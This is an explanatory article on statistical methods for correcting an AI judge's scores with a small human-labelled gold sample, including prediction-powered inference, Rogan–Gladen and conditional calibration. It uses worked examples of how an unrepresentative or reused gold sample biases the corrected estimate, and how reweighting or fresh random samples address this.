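# Unrepresentative or reused gold samples in bias-corrected AI evaluation

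## How a small human-checked sample corrects an AI judge's scores

Bias-corrected AI evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating the quality of a large collection of AI outputs when people can check only a few. The evaluator first runs a *judge*, an AI model that labels outputs acceptable or not, over the whole collection. People then label a small *gold sample* of those outputs. Comparing these trusted labels with the judge's shows how often the judge errs and in which direction. The evaluator uses that comparison to correct the judge's average over the *target outputs*, the outputs whose true average quality the evaluation should estimate.

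The idea is decades older than language models. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from a diagnostic test that makes mistakes, and statistical offices have studied it for classifiers that, for example, detect solar panels in aerial photographs. Every version requires the judge's errors in the gold sample to resemble its errors on the target outputs. This condition fails when the gold sample is unrepresentative of the target outputs, and it can also fail when the evaluator has already used the gold labels for something else, such as improving the judge.

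### Why a raw judge average misleads

Many researchers skip the correction. They compare the judge with people on a small sample, report a high agreement statistic, and then analyze the judge's scores as if people had given them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested this practice on 860 essays, written on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay on a five-point scale. Their average scores for the four topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15, differences that chance could easily produce (p = 0.47).

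Six judge models from six providers scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the raters was a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers conventionally call 0.66 "substantial agreement". A standard test on the panel's raw scores then found a spurious difference between the topics (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴). Three of the six pairwise comparisons were significant, and essays on distance learning appeared 0.17 points worse than essays on positive attitudes. These results came from the judges' errors. On average, the judges overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated essays about distance learning by 0.06, and 860 scores are enough for biases of that size to produce significant results.

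After a correction based on the human scores for the 30 essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of those essays. The corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of them, and in 3.7% it also found a significant pair of topics, which a researcher would need to write up the result. The raw test does not depend on which essays people check, so it gave the false finding every time. The human averages for the four topics are close but not identical, so these percentages are only approximate error rates. The uncorrected effect was small, and the correction mostly worked by showing how uncertain that effect was.

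The high κ did not reveal the judge's tilt towards one topic because κ pools agreement over all the essays, and such a tilt barely lowers it. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding from raw scores was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because less random noise in a judge's scores raises its agreement with people but also makes any bias stand out more. With yes-or-no labels, a higher κ does lower the risk, but one simulated judge with κ = 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

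Bias can also hide a real difference. Arawjo simulated a judge biased toward long answers and had it compare two versions of a writing assistant, the better of which wrote shorter text. The true gain was 1.5 points out of 25. The judge's raw scores gave an estimate of −0.08, and correcting them with 15 human labels per version gave 1.43.

### A running example with 10,000 outputs

The arithmetic is simplest with binary labels. Let Z be an output's true label (1 if acceptable, 0 if not), Ẑ the judge's label, and θ the true share of acceptable outputs. Suppose 60% of 10,000 target outputs are acceptable, so θ = 0.60. The judge passes 90% of the acceptable outputs (its *sensitivity*, q1 = 0.90) and fails 70% of the unacceptable ones (its *specificity*, q0 = 0.70).

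| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Unacceptable | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The judge passes 6,600 of the 10,000 outputs, so the raw score is 0.66, while the true pass rate is 0.60. It wrongly passes 1,200 outputs and wrongly fails 600. These mistakes partly cancel, leaving 600 extra passes, an error of 0.06.

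For any θ, the judge's expected average p is

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)·(1 − θ) = (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0).

The factor q1 + q0 − 1 is *Youden's J*, which is zero for a judge no better than chance and one for a perfect judge. Here J = 0.60, and the formula becomes p = 0.6θ + 0.3. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with the same error rates and points out that its raw score is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when θ is above it. The slope of 0.6 also makes differences between models look smaller than they are. If a new version of a model raises the share of acceptable outputs from 0.60 to 0.70, the raw score rises only from 0.66 to 0.72, a gain of six points instead of ten.

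Ordinary error bars account for sampling noise but not for the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of this judge at each of 21 values of θ, with 1,000 outputs per simulation. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ. Their corrected interval, which used 200 gold labels, contained it close to 95% of the time at all 21 values.

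### Three ways to correct the score

A random number generator picks 200 of the 10,000 outputs, and people label them. The proportions in a real sample would differ slightly from those in the full table, but this example assumes they match exactly to keep the arithmetic simple. The sample then has 108 acceptable outputs that the judge passed, 12 acceptable ones that it failed, 24 unacceptable ones that it passed and 56 unacceptable ones that it failed.

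The *difference estimator* works with the *residual*, the true label minus the judge's label, Z − Ẑ. The residual is +1 where the judge failed an acceptable output, −1 where it passed an unacceptable one, and 0 where it was right. The estimator adds the mean residual in the gold sample to the judge's average on the target outputs:

estimate = mean of Ẑ on the target outputs + mean of (Z − Ẑ) on the gold sample.

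The gold sample gives a correction of (12 − 24)/200 = −0.06, so the corrected score is 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60. This is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a framework from 2023 that also covers quantities such as regression coefficients. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) observe in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that, for plain averages, PPI coincides with an estimator survey statisticians already knew. The method needs no model of how the judge errs, and it works for graded scores as well as yes-or-no labels.

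The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which dates from 1978, goes through the judge's error rates. Solving the formula for p above gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J.

In the gold sample, the judge passed 108 of 120 acceptable outputs and failed 56 of 80 unacceptable ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and its estimated specificity is 0.70. The corrected score is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.60. Dividing by J makes this estimator unstable when the judge performs close to chance, because J is then close to zero and small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the result.

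The *conditional calibration estimator* uses the columns of the same table. Of the 132 gold outputs that the judge passed, 108 are acceptable, a share of 0.818. Of the 68 that it failed, 12 are acceptable, a share of 0.176. Weighting those shares by the judge's pass and fail rates on the target outputs gives 0.66 × 0.818 + 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying step as a translation, in which the gold sample shows what human label to expect for each judge label and the evaluator averages those expectations over the full set.

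With a random gold sample, the three estimators estimate the same quantity but differ in how much their results vary around it. The table below gives approximate 95% margins of error for the running example, calculated from the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues. The last row is PPI++, a refinement of the difference estimator.

| Method, with 200 human labels | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
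| Human labels alone | 0.60 | ± 0.068 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.60 | ± 0.087 |
| Difference estimator (PPI) | 0.60 | ± 0.059 |
| Conditional calibration | 0.60 | ± 0.054 |
| PPI++ at its best weight | 0.60 | ± 0.054 |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen estimator does worse than averaging the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) reports a proof that conditional calibration always has a smaller mean squared error than Rogan–Gladen when the gold sample is random. The reason to use Rogan–Gladen is that it can stay accurate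 when the gold sample is not random and its share of acceptable outputs differs from that of the target outputs.

PPI++ addresses a weakness of the plain difference estimator, which takes the judge's labels at full strength even when they carry little information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, put a weight λ on the judge's contribution:

estimate = mean of Z on the gold sample + λ × (mean of Ẑ on the target outputs − mean of Ẑ on the gold sample).

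At λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and at λ = 0 it is the average of the human labels. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate if both samples come from the same distribution, so the evaluator can choose the λ that gives the shortest confidence interval. In large samples, this interval is essentially never longer than the one from human labels alone.

The best weight λ in the running example is about 0.63. Arawjo recommends a planning formula that expresses the gain as an equivalent number of human labels, based on the squared correlation between judge and human labels. That squared correlation is about 0.39 here, so the 200 gold labels combined with the judge are as informative as about 321 gold labels alone. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests looking for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge below 0.2, so this judge falls just short of the recommended level.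 The estimate of λ is noisy when there are very few gold labels, and Arawjo's software does not report corrected results from fewer than 15.

### The bias identity

All of these results assumed a gold sample that mirrors the target outputs. What happens without that assumption takes two lines of algebra. Let a subscript T mark an average over the target outputs and G an expected average over outputs chosen the way the gold sample was. The difference estimator has the expected value

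mean_T(Ẑ) + mean_G(Z − Ẑ).

The truth is θ = mean_T(Z), and one can always write this as mean_T(Ẑ) + mean_T(Z − Ẑ). Subtracting the second expression from the first removes the judge's average and leaves

**bias = mean residual in the gold sample − mean residual in the target outputs.**

This identity does not depend on the judge's accuracy, so a poor judge widens the interval without biasing the estimate. For example, a judge that passes half of all outputs at random has a raw score of 0.50. If it wrongly fails 30% of the outputs and wrongly passes 20%, the mean residual is +0.10, and the difference estimator returns 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. The margin is ± 0.098, wider than the ± 0.068 from human labels alone. PPI++ would avoid the extra width by moving λ to zero.

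A gold sample that doesn't match the target outputs shifts the corrected estimate. Suppose the people choosing which of the original judge's outputs to check tend to avoid long, fluent answers, which the judge most often passes by mistake. Wrong passes then make up 8% of the gold sample but 12% of the target outputs, while wrong fails make up 6% of both. The mean residual is −0.02 in the gold sample instead of the true −0.06, so the estimate is 0.64 instead of 0.60. The correction has removed only a third of the judge's error, and nothing in the calculation shows that the rest remains.

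More judge scores cannot fix this, because the judge's average no longer appears in the identity. They also hardly narrow the interval. With a random gold sample of 200, going from 10,000 judge-scored outputs to an unlimited number reduces the difference estimator's margin only from 0.059 to 0.058. More human labels do narrow the interval, but if people choose which outputs to label in the same lopsided way, it narrows around the wrong value. The interval from 200 such labels, about 0.59 to 0.69, still contains the true value, but the interval from 2,000, about 0.62 to 0.66, does not.

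By this identity, the bias is zero whenever the mean residual Z − Ẑ is the same in the gold sample and the target outputs, even if the two differ in topic, length or difficulty. Conversely, two samples with the same topics and the same raw judge score can still have different mean residuals. For PPI++, Z − λẐ replaces Z − Ẑ in the identity. At λ = 0 the bias is the difference in true quality between the two samples, so falling back on human labels alone offers no protection against an unrepresentative sample. Rogan–Gladen instead requires the judge's error rates to match, and conditional calibration requires the share of acceptable outputs within each judge label to match, so a mismatch that biases one estimator may not bias another.

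### How outputs come to lack a human label

Statisticians treat the unchecked outputs as a missing-data problem because every output has a true label, but nobody has recorded most of them. Whether the gold sample can represent the rest depends on the *labelling probability*, π, which is the chance that a person checks a given output. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

- *Missing completely at random*: every output has the same π. A script that draws 200 output numbers out of 10,000 by lot, with reviewers who label all 200, produces this case.
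- *Missing at random*: π varies, but only with things on record for every output, such as the judge's label, the topic or the length. An evaluator who has people check every output the judge failed and one in ten of those it passed is in this position. The name is unfortunate, as the selection is deliberate.
- *Missing not at random*: π still depends on the true label after everything on record is taken into account. Suppose reviewers may skip outputs they find confusing, and confusing outputs are more often unacceptable than others with the same judge label, topic and length. The gold sample then looks better than the collection it came from, and the records contain no way to tell by how much.

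Original PPI assumes the strictest of these, missing completely at random. The assumption enters through the standard formula, which, as Song and colleagues show, gives every output the same labelling probability, the size of the gold sample divided by the total, so every residual counts equally. If people checked outputs the judge failed more often than outputs it passed, the unweighted mean residual reflects a different mix of outputs from the one being evaluated. An evaluator who knows each output's labelling probability, π, can weight the residuals to restore the original mix. When labels are missing not at random, the data alone are not enough to make this correction. Song and colleagues created this situation in a dataset of house prices and predictions from satellite images, and every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the ordinary analysis that ignored the predictions.

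Original PPI also assumes that the judge was built without the gold labels. If an evaluator adjusts the judge's prompt until it does well on the gold sample, the residuals there become smaller than those on the target outputs, and by the bias identity the correction is then too small. Statisticians call this reuse *double-dipping*. It can bias the corrected score even if the evaluator drew the gold sample at random. Song and colleagues regard both assumptions as largely untestable from the data, so the evaluator has to ensure they hold when collecting and using the labels.

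## Drawing the gold sample from the outputs being scored

Drawing the gold sample at random from the target outputs is the simplest way to make the judge's errors on the sample match its errors on those outputs, whatever the errors are.

### The random draw

In the running example, the evaluator lists all 10,000 target outputs and draws 200 of them uniformly at random. People label all 200, and the judge scores them with the same prompt and settings it uses for the other 9,800.

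The corrected score describes only the outputs on the list. If the list covers this month's traffic, a claim about next month's needs an argument that nothing relevant will change.

Labelling every output drawn is the step most likely to go wrong, because reviewers like to skip confusing ones. If they leave 20 of the 200 unlabelled, the evaluator can find the lowest and highest possible estimates by counting all 20 as unacceptable, then all 20 as acceptable. Switching one output's label changes the sum of the residuals by 1, so the two estimates differ by 20/200 = 0.10, which is more than the 0.06 error in the raw score. Replacing the skipped outputs with clearer ones hides this uncertainty without reducing it.

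A random sample rarely matches the target outputs exactly. If 60% of the target outputs are acceptable, about 95% of random samples of 200 will contain between 53% and 67% acceptable outputs. The confidence interval accounts for this random variation, but not for any bias introduced by collecting the sample in another way.

Teams often have such a sample already. Lee and colleagues point out that human labels are costly, so teams collect them in advance and keep them fixed, often to study how the judge errs. The outputs to be scored meanwhile keep arriving in new batches. The usual departures from a random draw are:

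- *Curated hard cases*, such as outputs that drew complaints. These contain fewer acceptable outputs than ordinary traffic, and the judge may make different mistakes on them.
- *Public benchmark labels*, which come from other prompts and other models. The raters may also have had a different standard for "acceptable". That changes the true label Z itself, and none of the estimators can correct for it.
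- *Early traffic*, which reflects what the first users asked and how the model answered at the time.
- *One language or domain*, usually the one for which the team could find reviewers.

### When the share of acceptable outputs differs

*Label shift* is the best understood of these mismatches. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) defines it as a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of features within each label stays the same. A fixed judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore do not change.

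Suppose the team uses 200 curated cases of which only 30% are acceptable, and the judge's error rates are still 0.90 and 0.70.

| Gold sample | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Unacceptable | 42 | 98 | 140 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The mean residual is (6 − 42)/200 = −0.18, so the difference estimator gives 0.66 − 0.18 = 0.48. This correction is too large because the curated sample contains more unacceptable outputs than a random one would, which creates more chances for a wrong pass. The corrected estimate is 0.12 too low, twice the error in the raw score.

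Conditional calibration does worse. Only 54 of the 96 gold outputs the judge passed are acceptable (0.563), as are 6 of the 104 it failed (0.058). Applying those shares to the target outputs gives 0.66 × 0.563 + 0.34 × 0.058 = 0.39.

Rogan–Gladen uses the rows of the table. The judge passed 54 of 60 acceptable outputs and failed 98 of 140 unacceptable ones, so the estimated rates are again 0.90 and 0.70, and the corrected score is 0.60.

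Bayes' rule explains the difference. Among outputs the judge passes, the share that are truly acceptable is

P(Z = 1 | Ẑ = 1) = q1·θ / (q1·θ + (1 − q0)·(1 − θ)).

The right-hand side of the formula contains θ, the share of acceptable outputs. With θ = 0.60 the formula gives 0.54/0.66 = 0.818, and with θ = 0.30 it gives 0.27/0.48 = 0.563. A pass is weaker evidence of quality where good outputs are rare, just as a positive medical test is weaker evidence of disease where the disease is rare. Conditional calibration applies 0.563 to target outputs for which the right figure is 0.818. Rogan–Gladen uses the probability of the judge's label given the true label, which does not contain θ.

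Under label shift, the mean residual is (1 − J)·θ − (1 − q0), so the difference estimator's bias is 1 − J times the gap between the two shares of acceptable outputs. Here that is 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.12. For conditional calibration, the multiplier is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between judge and human labels in the gold sample. The table below lists these multipliers with the assumptions that Lee and colleagues give for each estimator.

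| Method | What must match between gold sample and target outputs | Share of the gap that becomes bias | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Share of acceptable outputs | 1 | 100% |
| Conditional calibration | Share of acceptable outputs within each judge label | 1 − r² | 70% |
| Difference estimator | Distribution of residuals (for the bias, only their mean) | 1 − J | 40% |
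| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0 | 0% |

PPI++ at its best weight behaves almost exactly like conditional calibration here and also gives about 0.39. Both have narrow intervals because they rely heavily on the gold sample's own share of acceptable outputs, which is wrong in this case. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.42 to 0.54 for the difference estimator and 0.32 to 0.46 for conditional calibration, and neither contains the true value. Rogan–Gladen's interval is wider, from about 0.51 to 0.69, and contains it.

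### Tests of label shift

Lee and colleagues simulated this situation with the same error rates. They held the true share of acceptable outputs at 0.5 in 1,000 target outputs and varied it from 0.25 to 0.75 in a gold sample of 200. They averaged the results over 10,000 runs for each setting. Rogan–Gladen was unbiased at every setting. The difference estimator, conditional calibration and the average of the human labels were all biased whenever the two shares differed.

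With 25% acceptable outputs in the gold sample, the multipliers above give an expected bias of −0.10 for the difference estimator, −0.18 for conditional calibration and −0.25 for human labels alone. The raw judge score is too high by 0.10, so the difference estimator replaces an overestimate with an underestimate of the same size.

A test on real preference data showed the same pattern. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a form of conditional calibration for continuous scores, which fits a rising curve from the judge's score to the expected true label and averages the curve over the target outputs. The paper compares this method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, where the first answer won about half the time, and varies the share of wins in the gold sample. Rogan–Gladen's average absolute bias stayed below 0.007. The continuous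 method was off by −0.14 when the gold sample had 30% wins and by +0.14 when it had 70%, so its bias was roughly 70% of the gap between the gold sample's win rate and the actual win rate.

With no shift, the continuous method was much more precise than Rogan–Gladen, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.009 against 0.032. But its bias grew in proportion to the mismatch, so a gap of only four or five percentage points would make the two methods about equally accurate.

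Both tests changed only the balance of labels, which is the most favourable setting for Rogan–Gladen. Real gold samples seldom differ from the target outputs in that way alone. Lee, Ma and Zhao describe label shift as a reasonable assumption when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. With AI outputs, the features determine the label, because people read the text and then decide whether it is acceptable. Pure label shift does arise when an evaluator selects by true label, for instance by randomly drawing 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable outputs from the target outputs. If the gold sample consists of complaints or of answers in another language, the judge's error rates are likely to change as well.

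### When the judge's error rates differ

Suppose the gold sample has the right share of acceptable outputs, 60%, but its unacceptable outputs are easy to spot. The judge fails 90% of them, against 70% in the target outputs. Rogan–Gladen then gives

(0.66 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70.

The truth is still 0.60 and the raw score 0.66, so the correction has moved the score further from the truth. The difference estimator is also too high, at 0.68. Its bias is the error in specificity times the share of unacceptable outputs, 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. Rogan–Gladen divides this by the gold sample's J of 0.80, which gives a bias of 0.10. With a gold-sample J of 0.40, the same mismatch would give a bias of 0.20.

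The next table gives all three estimators under four kinds of gold sample.

| Gold sample | Difference estimator | Conditional calibration | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the target outputs | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30% acceptable, same error rates | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 60% acceptable, specificity 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 30% acceptable, specificity 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

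In the last row, the difference estimator comes closest to the truth only because the errors from two mismatches happen to nearly cancel. An evaluator who does not know how the gold sample differs from the target outputs therefore cannot pick a safe estimator.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges' error rates by subject on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. When Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B, its Youden's J was 0.397 in maths (95% interval 0.297 to 0.494) and 0.094 in biology (−0.056 to 0.247), so in biology it may have been no better than chance. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.642 in maths and 0.181 in biology on the same model's answers. If an evaluator used Mistral Large's error rates from maths to correct biology scores, the corrected scores would show only 0.094/0.397, or about 24%, of any real difference.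 A true gain of ten points would look like a gain of about 2.4.

The length and style of the answers in the gold sample matter too. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of qualitative interviews, examined the 40 cases where AI judges and people disagreed most. In 10 of them, the interviewee gave a short confirmation such as "mm-hmm", which the judge rated lower than people did on most dimensions. In 19, the interviewee used terms from their own culture or context without explaining them, such as Marines' abbreviations. These counts suggest that a gold sample of long answers in plain language would miss some of the judge's worst mistakes, but they come only from the largest disagreements, so they don't give the error rate for short or jargon-filled answers in general.

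Difficulty is harder to handle because people and AI judges find different things difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared the two on ratings of summaries and found that the hard cases overlapped only partly. Coherence was harder for people to rate, while consistency with the source was harder for the AI judges. The features that predicted the judges' difficulty with consistency included the number of digits and negations. So a team that collects cases its own reviewers found hard can't assume that the judge's error rates on those cases are worse than usual, or even guess the direction of the bias.

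Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then combining the groups. The judge's error rates can then depend on length, and the share of acceptable outputs can still differ between the gold sample and the target outputs. But splitting the labels into smaller samples makes the estimates less precise, especially in groups where J is low.

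Landesberg and Narayan instead added answer length to their calibration curve. They tested this on their main benchmark of five model configurations, where GPT-5 rather than people supplied the reference labels. The share of model pairs ranked correctly rose from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in the models' estimated scores also rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026.

### Reweighting an unrepresentative sample

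An evaluator who knows how the gold sample differs from the target outputs can reweight the sample to match them. This method assumes *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs differs between the two sets but the true label relates to the inputs in the same way in both. Here the "inputs" are the recorded features of each output, such as its length, topic and language.

Suppose half of the 10,000 target outputs are short and half are long, with 60% acceptable in each half. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 on short outputs and 0.50 on long ones, which averages to 0.70. The gold sample has 180 short outputs and only 20 long ones. Without weights, the difference estimator gives 0.66, conditional calibration 0.65 and Rogan–Gladen 0.68. Because the sample contains so few long outputs, these corrections either barely change the judge's raw rate of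 0.66 or move it further from the true rate of 0.60.

The weight for each group is its share of the target outputs divided by its share of the gold sample:

w(x) = share of x in the target outputs / share of x in the gold sample.

Statisticians call this weight the *density ratio*. Short outputs get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and long outputs get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The mean residual is +0.02 for short outputs and −0.14 for long ones, so the weighted mean is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × (−0.14) = −0.06. This brings the difference estimator back to 0.60. Applying the same weights to the counts corrects the other two estimators.

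*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) derives the weights from the labelling probability, π. If the score should describe all the outputs, checked and unchecked, each residual gets the weight 1/π. If it should describe only the unchecked outputs, the weight is (1 − π)/π, the inverse of the odds of being checked. This second weight applies to an old gold sample from outside the target outputs. The example has 5,000 unchecked short outputs for 180 checked ones, and 5,000 unchecked long outputs for 20 checked ones. The weights are therefore 27.8 for short outputs and 250 for long ones, the same one-to-nine ratio as before.

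With many features, the evaluator has to estimate the ratio. A common method is to train a classifier to tell gold outputs from target outputs, then convert its probabilities into odds and use them as weights. The more an output resembles the target set, the more weight it gets.

This extra step matters because the first treatment of covariate shift in prediction-powered inference assumed that the difference between the two distributions was fully known. In *Towards the Efficient Inference by Incorporating Automated Computational Phenotypes under Covariate Shift*, Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider that assumption unrealistic and develop estimators that use weights estimated from data. They study medical records, where experts review a selected group of patients and an algorithm classifies every patient.

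**Overlap.** Weighting can increase a group's influence only if the gold sample includes that group. Zou and colleagues therefore require the labelling probability to stay above some positive minimum for every kind of output. Their example is a social media company that labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. If small accounts have no chance of selection, their density ratio is infinite, and reweighting comments from other accounts cannot show how the judge errs on theirs.

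**Variance.** Large weights make the estimate depend on a few labels. This effect is usually summarized by the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 72 for the 200 labels in the example. Here, 72 overstates the precision because the judge's errors vary more on long outputs, where the sample is sparsest. The 95% margin of the weighted difference estimator is about ± 0.110, against ± 0.059 for a random sample of 200. A random sample of 56 outputs would be as precise as the weighted sample. The formula for the lowest attainable variance in Ying and colleagues contains the square of the weights, which is why a few large weights increase the variance so much.

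A high effective sample size does not prove good overlap, since it depends only on the outputs in the sample. Landesberg and Narayan reweighted one model's logged answers to stand in for answers by other configurations. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size was over 80% of the full sample, but the method ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. For the configurations that really differed from the first model, only 19% to 49% of its logged answers were typical of the new configuration. Unreliable probability calculations added to the problem. Generating and scoring new answers gave 94% accuracy.

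Weighting by length corrects only for differences in length. Suppose the short target outputs cover a new topic that nobody recorded. The judge still passes 58% of them, as it did in the gold sample, but only 50% are acceptable instead of 60%. The true overall share of acceptable outputs is now 55%, but the weighted estimate is still 60%.

Ying and colleagues separate what an evaluator can check from what must be assumed. The judge has scored both sets, so the evaluator can compare its pass rates on short outputs. But without human labels from the target outputs, the evaluator can't test whether a short output that the judge passed is equally likely to be acceptable in both sets. In this example, the pass rates are identical and the estimate is still wrong.

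In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this limit for a judge that reports probabilities. They construct two target sets with identical inputs and judge scores but different true labels. A method that uses only old labels and unlabelled target outputs must treat both sets the same way, so it is badly wrong on at least one of them.

### Drawing a fresh sample instead

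Fresh labels from the target outputs avoid this assumption. In the length example, 56 new random labels match the precision of 200 old reweighted ones, and they remain valid even if the judge's errors also depend on topic, language or something nobody recorded. Using them doesn't require training a classifier or guessing which features matter.

Afrin and Shihab compared reweighting labels from an old task with collecting a few labels from the new one, as ways to adjust judges' probabilities. They covered eight kinds of task, including maths, summarisation and code. Exact weights are correct in theory under covariate shift, and their weighting code worked on shifts they constructed to test it. On the real tasks, weights estimated from the wording of the questions failed, and they traced the failure to this limited description of the text. Adjusting the judge's probabilities with 16 labels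 from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09, against 0.34 for an adjustment fitted on the old task. The result favours collecting even a few labels from the new task, although the two adjustments also differed in form, most of the judges were small models, and automatic rules supplied the correct answers.

Sixteen labels are far too few to estimate an average score on their own. In the running example, the difference estimator would have a margin of about ±0.21 with that many labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new target, mainly to check whether an old calibration still holds.

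Old labels can still save money when the evaluator understands how they differ from the target outputs. In the length example, a team could keep its 200 labels and label another 30 outputs drawn at random from the long target outputs, which would reduce the margin of the reweighted estimate from ± 0.110 to about ± 0.072. The old labels would still have to be representative within each length group, and the team can't verify that for the short group without labelling some short target outputs as well.

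## Choosing which outputs people check after the judge has scored them

A random gold sample uses most of the reviewers' time on outputs that the judge labels correctly. An evaluator may prefer to have people check outputs the judge marked as failing, or those where its label seemed uncertain. This makes sense when bad outputs are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so one missed defect changes the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with extra defects gives a better estimate of that rate, but the evaluator must reweight the sample to match the real mix of outputs.

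Whether reweighting can work depends on how the outputs reached the reviewers.

| How outputs reach a reviewer | Type of missing label | Can weighting correct the score? |
|---|---|---|
| By judge label or score, with a known chance above zero for every output | Missing at random | Yes |
| By judge label or score, with no chance for some outputs | No labels at all for some scores | No, the data give only a range |
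| By a reviewer's hunch or a user's complaint | Missing not at random | No |

*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for the first case that also handles missing feature values.

### Selecting by the judge's label

Suppose people check a random 320 of the 3,400 outputs that the judge failed and a random 80 of the 6,600 that it passed. The gold sample then looks like this, rounded to whole outputs:

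| Gold sample | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 65 | 56 | 121 |
| Unacceptable | 15 | 264 | 279 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

An evaluator who ignores how the gold sample was selected gets a mean residual of (56 − 15)/400 = +0.10, and the difference estimator gives 0.76. The true correction is −0.06, so the estimated correction has the wrong sign. This happens because outputs the judge failed make up 80% of the gold sample but only 34% of the target outputs. The judge's only possible mistake on these outputs is failing an acceptable one, which gives a positive residual.

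Rogan–Gladen does much worse. The judge seems to pass only 65 of 121 acceptable outputs and to fail 264 of 279 unacceptable ones, so the estimate is

(0.66 + 0.946 − 1) / (0.537 + 0.946 − 1) = 0.606 / 0.483 = 1.25.

A share of acceptable outputs cannot exceed 1. Conditional calibration gives 0.66 × 65/80 + 0.34 × 56/320 = 0.60, which is correct.

This reverses the ranking under label shift, where Rogan–Gladen was the only one of the three to give 0.60. Selecting outputs by the judge's label distorts its error rates in the checked sample but preserves the shares of its passes and of its fails that are acceptable, whereas selecting by true label does the reverse. About 82% of the judge's passes are acceptable however many of them people check, and conditional calibration needs only that share and the corresponding one for fails.

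Medical researchers call the problem *verification bias*. Doctors often reserve an invasive reference test, such as a biopsy, for patients who screen positive, so most patients with a confirmed diagnosis had a positive screening result. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct for this when the decision to verify depends only on the screening result and other recorded facts. The method uses the verified patients to estimate the share who are sick within each screening result, and all patients to estimate how frequent each result is. Bayes' rule then gives the screening test's sensitivity and specificity.

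Here, a fail from the judge corresponds to a positive test. The raw counts overstate how often the judge catches unacceptable outputs (0.95 instead of 0.70) and understate how often it passes acceptable ones (0.54 instead of 0.90). The Begg–Greenes calculation gives 0.69 and 0.90. The first rate is slightly off because the table is rounded to whole outputs.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

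The 1/π weights from the previous section also repair the difference estimator here. Statisticians call the method *inverse-probability weighting*:

estimate = (1/N) × [sum of Ẑ over all N outputs + sum of (Z − Ẑ)/π over the checked outputs].

In the example, π is 320/3,400 = 0.094 for failed outputs and 80/6,600 = 0.012 for passed ones. Each checked output therefore represents 10.6 outputs if it failed and 82.5 if it passed. The weighted correction is (56 × 10.6 − 15 × 82.5)/10,000 = −0.06, which returns the estimate to 0.60. Applying the same weights to the four counts in the table also returns the Rogan–Gladen estimate to 0.60.

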